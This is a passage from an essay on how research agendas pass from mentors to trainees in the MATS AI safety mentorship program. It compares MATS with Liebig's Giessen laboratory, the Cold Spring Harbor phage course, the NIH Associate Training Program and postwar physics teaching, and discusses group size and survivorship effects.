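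They also matched students from big and small groups who were similar in other respects, such as early publications and the mentor's productivity, and group size still predicted survival. But matching can't account for unmeasured differences. A student may choose a large group because they don't want an academic career. One commenter on Slashdot chose a large lab so that the adviser would leave him alone and he could finish quickly.

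Gaps in the data could also exaggerate the result. The records come from a website where volunteers enter who trained whom, and the volunteers may be more likely to leave out students who quit research. If so, some groups would appear both smaller and more successful than they were. The researchers acknowledge that missing records could affect group size, and they tried to limit the problem by using only the three best-covered fields.

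The success of those who stayed is even harder to interpret, because a high dropout rate can make a mentor's remaining students look impressive just because the weaker ones have left. Suppose that 100 students join small groups and another 100, with the same range of ability, join large ones. If the best 61 stay in the small groups and the best 33 stay in the large ones, those who stay in the large groups will be better on average, even if everyone received identical training.

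Among all students in the preprint, including those who dropped out, those from small groups had more citations a year on average and, except in chemistry, trained more students of their own. A rough calculation for physics shows how the advantage of big groups among survivors can reverse when dropouts are included. Survivors from big groups were most recently overrepresented among highly cited scientists by about 18%. If equal numbers start in each kind of group, and 33% survive from big groups and 61% from small ones, people from big groups make up 35% of the survivors and about 41% of the highly cited scientists. The other 59% come from small groups, so a student starting in a small group would have the better chance of becoming highly cited.

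The researchers think that students in large groups compete for the mentor's attention. In the preprint, students from large groups who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. This fits their explanation, but a busy mentor may also choose to write papers with the students who already seem most likely to succeed.

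A large group may be worse for each student but still good for the mentor's lineage. At the 1990 survival rates in physics, 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones, a mentor with three students would have 1.8 successors on average, and one with ten would have 3.3. A large group produces more successors than a small one if it has at least 1.85 times as many students. Its survivors may also train more people. Among chemists and physicists who graduated in the early 1990s, those from large groups were less likely to train any students but more likely to train many.

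### How MATS streams compare

Most regular MATS mentors would eventually have big groups by the preprint's definition. In its example, a group of three is small and a group of five is big, although the actual cutoffs vary by year. A mentor who took an average of 1.2 scholars in each of two cohorts a year would have mentored 24 after ten years. Neel Nanda mentored about 60 in less than five years.

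Total training time is a misleading way to compare MATS with a doctoral lab, because doctoral students stay for years and overlap with many of the others, while most MATS scholars overlap only with their own cohort and perhaps a few people on extension. Sixty scholars at twelve weeks each add up to about 14 years of training, roughly as much as three five-year doctorates. If three quarters of them stayed for a six-month extension, the total would be about 36 years, or seven doctorates, which is about what a busy but not extraordinary lab provides over several years.

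The number of scholars a mentor has at once is a better guide to how much attention each one gets. Nanda had ten in winter 2023-24 and eight in summer 2025, so his scholars may well have competed for his time. Summer 2026 had about 1.2 scholars per mentor, so most other scholars probably had little competition within their stream. The ratio doesn't account for the mentor's regular job, which usually takes up most of the week and could also limit the time scholars get.

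Streams with several mentors may relieve crowding. NERDS, Sinatra's former research group in Copenhagen, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who are not too busy individually. A shared MATS stream could work similarly if each scholar has one mentor who is clearly responsible for them. But even a scholar who is their mentor's only mentee has just a few months to learn how that person thinks.

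## What happened when earlier sciences trained researchers in large numbers?

When earlier sciences trained researchers in large numbers, pupils seem to have kept their teachers' methods more often than their teachers' research problems. The evidence comes from four cases that each resemble MATS in a different way. Justus Liebig gave hundreds of chemists standard training at Giessen, in Germany. A summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, drew people from other sciences into the study of bacterial viruses within a few weeks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) selected young doctors for two or three years of supervised research. American physics departments grew very quickly after the Second World War, and their courses changed as classes got bigger.

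### Liebig's laboratory at Giessen

Liebig learned research in the winter of 1823-24 by working in Paris with the chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who could take only an occasional student. According to J. B. Morrell (1972), in *The Chemist Breeders*, Liebig left with precise techniques, some of the less tangible skills of research, and an ambition to train his own students as Gay-Lussac had trained him, but in a permanent teaching laboratory. He opened one at the University of Giessen in 1824. He had about 10 registered students in 1830 and about 65 in 1843.

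Students began with preliminary training, which included making pure substances from raw materials. They then did original research on their own under Liebig's general supervision. From 1839, the course ran six full days a week for eight or nine months, which is about as long as a MATS scholar gets with a six-month extension. It cost 78 florins, or less than £7, when a similar college in London charged £25 for tuition alone. Students who wanted a doctorate needed one to three years.

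So many students could do research because Liebig had perfected an apparatus for measuring the carbon in organic compounds. The chemist burns the compound and passes the gases through five glass bulbs of potassium hydroxide solution, which absorbs the carbon dioxide, then calculates the amount of carbon from the bulbs' gain in weight. Until about 1830, only a few of the best chemists could get accurate results. One of them, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, had to collect the gas in a bell jar over mercury, which took great skill.

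In an 1838 letter, Liebig boasted that Berzelius had needed 18 months for about 21 analyses, while his own laboratory had recently done 72 in three months without a failure, a rate about twenty times as fast. The comparison overstates how much the apparatus helped, since Liebig seems to have been comparing a laboratory with one man, but the difference was clearly large.

Morrell uses the term "knowledge factory" for a laboratory where simple, reliable techniques let ordinary students do competent research. By 1846, fifteen of Liebig's students had published 32 papers in a single year, all in the journal he controlled. As his student numbers grew, he had to standardize what he taught. He published a guide to organic analysis in 1837, and his pupils Heinrich Will and Remigius Fresenius soon wrote textbooks on the laboratory's other methods. Chemists who had never been to Giessen could learn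 at least part of what was taught there from a book.

Only a minority of Liebig's students took up his own problems. The historian Joseph Fruton counted more than 700 students of chemistry or pharmacy at Giessen between 1830 and 1850, of whom more than 300 took part in research in Liebig's group. By another estimate, only about a fifth of Liebig's students worked on problems in organic chemistry that he had suggested and directed. Many of the rest went into industry or government, where they helped spread his ideas. Looking only at his research group would miss most of his influence, but would give a better idea of who could continue his agenda.

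Fruton also found that 46 of Liebig's students became professors at universities or medical schools, roughly 6% of all the students Fruton counted, or 15% of those who did research. The reproduction number of 0.6 for MATS mentors assumes that 10% of scholars become mentors. Liebig's students were not dramatically more likely than that to become professors, so he produced dozens of successors mainly because he taught hundreds of students.

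Some of these successors copied the laboratory itself. In 1845, the new Royal College of Chemistry in London needed a professor. Liebig suggested three of his former assistants, Will, Fresenius and August Wilhelm Hofmann, and accepted the job's terms on Hofmann's behalf. Hofmann ran the college much as Liebig ran Giessen. ChemistryViews describes the college as a British attempt to have a "chemist factory" like Liebig's. The chain from Gay-Lussac through Liebig and Hofmann to Hofmann's own students is long enough to count as a lineage, and in the last part of it, teachers also passed on a way of training chemists.

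### Why Thomas Thomson's school died out

Morrell compares Liebig with Thomas Thomson, who was just as ambitious and opened a teaching laboratory at the University of Glasgow in 1818. Thomson's students helped him determine atomic weights and later analyzed minerals. But his methods were unreliable, and in 1827 Berzelius attacked his results so severely that his reputation never fully recovered. Mineral analysis was also a mature field, where he had to compete with many skilled chemists, while Liebig's field, organic chemistry, was just opening up.

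Thomson treated his students' research as his own property. He acknowledged their work but published most of it in two books as sole author, whereas Liebig's students published under their own names. Thomson eventually sent several of his better pupils to Giessen, and by 1839-40 he had only four students in his laboratory. After Thomson's death, one of Liebig's pupils succeeded him.

Many of Thomson's students did well in Glasgow's chemical industry, and Liebig gave Thomson part of the credit for the industry's growth. A MATS mentor could similarly launch many good careers without leaving anyone to continue the mentor's agenda.

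Morrell's emphasis on technique is persuasive, but comparing two laboratories that differed in many ways can't show which difference mattered most. Thomson was 58 before he got good premises, while Liebig got his own new building at 36. From 1839, the government of Hesse covered the expenses of up to fifteen of Liebig's laboratory students, whereas Thomson lost money on his students. Morrell also admits that his general model of a successful research school tends to idealize Liebig's success.

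*Origins and Spread of the 'Giessen Model' in University Science* (2023) puts more weight on the field. Chemists had recently discovered isomers, compounds with the same composition but different properties, and had begun to use written formulas as "paper tools" to reason about them. Together with Liebig's apparatus, these developments made organic chemistry unusually well suited to training students through research. A teacher with the same talent in another field might have had much less success.

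### The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, thought they were simple enough to use for studying fundamental questions about life. In 1945, he organized a summer course on them at Cold Spring Harbor. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a biographical memoir, describes it as the first of 26 annual phage courses, designed for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. Delbrück was the main instructor for only the first three.

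The course lasted just a few weeks, even less time than the main program at MATS. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy emphasizes the methods that generations of scientists learned there through hands-on work. New methods often let researchers answer questions that had been out of reach, and someone who already had a research position could go home and use them immediately.

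Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed in its annual report that many distinguished researchers had taken its summer courses before making their famous discoveries, and that they "often learned what was important to do" there. If so, people can pick up an important part of research taste in a few weeks. But the laboratory was praising its own courses and had its most successful participants in mind. It also said that it needed to choose bright students, some of whom would presumably have found important problems anyway.

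Several scientists helped Karl Gordon Lark before he arrived at the phage course. In Lark (2015), he recalls having an education but no focus. Over lunch, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had taken up biology, decided that Lark didn't need a job and should spend the summer taking either the phage course or another course in California. After Lark had visited Szilard's laboratory several times, Szilard and his colleague Aaron Novick chose the phage course, at Cold Spring Harbor. Lark asked the director there for work to pay his tuition. The director had none, but forwarded his application to Mark Adams, who by then ran the course and accepted him.

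In this case, an experienced researcher had already pointed the student toward the subject before the course. MATS applicants choose their own tracks and streams, but many have probably had similar advice from someone in the field. Even if a student stays in an area after a short course, something else may have brought them there.

People could also keep in touch with phage researchers after the course. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) recalled that for many years its annual symposium was in effect the professional meeting for molecular biologists, where they saw their friends and heard about unpublished data. Those who missed it could attend the phage meeting or lecture to one of the courses. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins, who studied the phage group in 1972, described how a small circle of researchers grew into a recognized specialty through ties like these. He looked at who had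 trained, worked and published together, which is a better guide to a lineage than an attendance list.

The phage course therefore probably introduced people to a community rather than training them completely. If MATS works the same way, what scholars do in the two or three years after the first ten weeks may matter more for an agenda's survival than what they learn during those weeks.

Cold Spring Harbor kept teaching scientists the newest techniques in a short summer course, but the course's content changed. By 1968, the laboratory was already asking whether its summer courses were still worthwhile or should become more "avant-garde". Johnston writes in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* that gene cloning and transposons (pieces of DNA that can move within a genome) had started a revolution in genetics by the mid-1970s. The course then took on its modern form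 and is now called Advanced Bacterial Genetics. Like the phage course, MATS has kept its format while the research inside it has changed, so the program's survival is weak evidence that any particular agenda will last.

### The NIH Associate Training Program

The NIH program began in 1953 with about 15 recent medical graduates and had 229 associates at its peak in 1973. The associates did research under NIH investigators on the campus in Bethesda, Maryland, and could take evening courses in the basic sciences. Most stayed two years and some stayed three. Christian Anfinsen, an NIH investigator and Nobel laureate, thought it important that associates work on problems they had chosen and not act as servants in a supervisor's research.

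In 1963, the program accepted 53 of 1,464 applicants, or 3.6%, compared with 5% to 6% at MATS in summer 2026. It counted as military service during the Vietnam War, so many doctors applied who would otherwise have had little interest in research. Former associates later jokingly called themselves the "Yellow Berets".

*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) compares 1,929 associates with 1,146 applicants who reached the interview stage but did not attend. All were men who applied between 1965 and 1975. The study became possible in 2015, when an NIH archivist found the index cards of unsuccessful applicants, which people thought had been destroyed. Everyone in the study had wanted to join and had passed the first round of selection, so a similar design could show how much MATS mentors influence their scholars.

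The comparison works only if interviewers couldn't tell which applicants would become good researchers, and there is some reason to think they couldn't. People who helped with the selection remembered that it was hard to judge applicants, most of whom had done no research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his studies in literature had helped him get in more than his interest in his interviewer's field, because the interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a medical school in Texas that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did about as well as the others.

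Still, those who got in had stronger records on average, including more publications and doctorates. The researchers corrected for this with the kind of weighting Azoulay used in his study of patenting. The table shows the averages before this correction. The third row comes from a 2021 revision of the study.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% |
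| Publications over whole career | 78 | 37 |
| Trainees who later won a major NIH grant, per person | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of articles using molecular biology techniques | 26% | 16% |

The associates' estimated lead in publications after training was 93% before weighting and between 60% and 68% with the researchers' preferred weights. The effect was at least as large among the 1,829 applicants who had published nothing when they applied, so the program doesn't seem to have depended on picking people who were already researchers. Part of the effect came from getting more doctors to do research. Among those who started their careers in research jobs, the associates' lead was smaller, sometimes by half.

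#### Did the associates keep the NIH's style of research?

The NIH was known for what people later called translational research, which connects laboratory biology with the treatment of patients. Doctors there could notice something odd in a patient, study it in a nearby laboratory and bring what they learned back to the ward. Azoulay and colleagues identified this style from the keywords that the National Library of Medicine attaches to articles. They counted an article as translational if it was about a disease and used either a molecular biology technique or a model organism, such as the fruit fly.

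The associates clearly kept doing more laboratory research, which made up a larger share of their articles throughout their later careers, even after weighting. The evidence for a distinctly translational style was weaker. Translational articles were also a larger share of their work, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The stronger evidence was that the associates were more likely to publish clinical trials that drew on translational research, and that patents cited a larger share of their articles.

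Azoulay and colleagues argue that selection alone is unlikely to explain these differences, because interviewers could hardly have tested applicants' aptitude for translational research. This is plausible, though applicants who liked laboratory work may have been keener to attend. The study shows that a program can influence how people do research for decades. It did not compare the associates' topics with their supervisors', so it does not show that a program can sustain an individual mentor's agenda.

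Associates who stayed for two years later published 48% more than applicants who did not attend, and those who stayed for three years or more published 101% more. However, supervisors probably encouraged the most promising associates to stay. Comparing MATS scholars who got an extension with those who didn't will have the same problem.

#### Did they train another generation?

In the 2021 revision, Azoulay and colleagues looked for the applicants' trainees. They counted someone as a trainee if that person, around the time of their highest degree, was first author on a paper that listed the applicant last, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. They then checked which trainees later won an R01 grant from the NIH.

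The associates averaged 0.76 such trainees each, more than three times as many as the other applicants, and they still trained more after the correction for their stronger records. This is the best evidence in the four cases that a short placement can affect a third generation. But 0.76 is less than one, so the associates did not fully replace themselves by this standard, and some of their trainees had presumably moved on to other topics. Many good researchers never win an R01, so a looser standard would give a higher number.

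After the draft effectively ended in 1973, the NIH could not fill all the program's places, and by 1976 the program had only 108 associates. Azoulay and colleagues write that later attempts to reproduce the training elsewhere were not particularly successful. They think the draft mattered partly because it brought so many talented doctors to one campus. An associate's success may therefore have owed as much to the other associates as to the supervisor, and the study can't separate the two influences.

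### Quantum mechanics in larger classes

American universities trained many more physicists after the Second World War, when the government and industry wanted more. The historian David Kaiser has studied how this growth affected courses in quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales. The theory gives extremely accurate predictions, but physicists have never agreed on what it means. They disagree, for example, about whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it.

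Kaiser looked at lecture notes, textbooks and exam questions, and found that larger classes were taught less about these interpretive questions and spent their time on calculations instead. A teacher with a hundred students can grade calculations quickly, but reading their essays on what a measurement is, or discussing the question with each of them, takes much longer.

Growth may not have been the only cause. Employers wanted physicists who could calculate, and many teachers had spent the war on practical problems, so teachers might have spent less time on interpretation even with small classes. Students learned the theory well enough to use it but missed practice in questioning its foundations. This gap is easy to overlook because it would not have hurt their published results.

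The same could happen at MATS, because all scholars have to present results after ten or twelve weeks, and an experiment is easier to finish and judge in that time than a conceptual argument. Class size would not be the cause, since most scholars have a mentor nearly to themselves. This is consistent with Ryan Kidd's impression that theoretical researchers have become a smaller share of MATS scholars, and with the small size of the agent foundations stream, though that agenda also has few mentors.

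### What lasted, and where MATS differs

The cases differ most in what they cost.

| Case | What pupils kept | Evidence of a further generation | What was lost or hard to sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giessen | Mostly methods | 46 pupils became professors | A broader education |
| Phage course | Methods, and for some the agenda | Others taught the course for 23 years after Delbrück | The original subject |
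| NIH program | A preference for laboratory methods | 0.76 grant-winning trainees per associate | The concentration of talent |
| Postwar physics | Methods of calculation | Not measured here | Questions of interpretation |

The loss at Giessen was probably the least painful. Liebig's students worked on chemistry all day and had little to do with the rest of the university. They did not aspire to the broad humanistic education that the University of Berlin stood for, and many lacked the classical school certificate that students normally needed. Liebig's colleagues thought he was lowering standards by admitting them, but the students seem to have been too proud of belonging to his laboratory to mind.

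Giessen and the phage course are imperfect models for MATS because each had a working technique to teach. A Giessen student could learn a reliable method, apply it to a new compound and have a publishable result within months. Newcomers to AI safety can also learn some techniques quickly, such as training probes or steering a model with vectors. But checking whether the results make AI systems safer is much harder than checking whether a chemist has measured the carbon in a compound correctly.

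Sparse autoencoders might have become interpretability's equivalent of Liebig's apparatus, because many newcomers could apply them to one model after another, and each application could produce a paper. Then Neel Nanda's scholars and his own team found that simpler methods often did better on practical tasks. A technique can spread quickly through a mentorship program before anyone knows how useful it is. Liebig's pupils faced less of this risk because other chemists could repeat their analyses.

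Each case also had one dominant leader. Liebig decided what his laboratory worked on, controlled a journal and helped his pupils get jobs. Delbrück had less formal power, but he started the course and taught it himself until others could take over. No mentor has such a position at MATS, where about a hundred mentors with rival agendas share the scholars' attention. A scholar who loses interest in one agenda can find another elsewhere in the program, which would have been much harder at Giessen. A single large stream such as Nanda's resembles the earlier cases more closely, but even he competes with other mentors for scholars and doesn't control where they publish.

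The NIH program is a better match for MATS as a whole. It had many supervisors working on different topics, selected associates centrally before matching them with laboratories, and surrounded them with talented peers. The associates learned a shared approach to research that didn't depend on any one supervisor. MATS may similarly pass on habits common to most of its streams, such as running quick experiments on language models, more reliably than it passes on individual agendas. But the NIH associates had at least two years to learn this approach, and most had already finished medical school and part of their hospital training.

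The associates also finished at a good time, because American medical schools were expanding just after the Vietnam War and they found posts where they could train others in the same style. Liebig's pupils benefited too when universities and governments set up new laboratories. MATS alumni can't count on similar luck, because by Kidd's figures, applications to the program have been growing much faster than the number of people working in the field.
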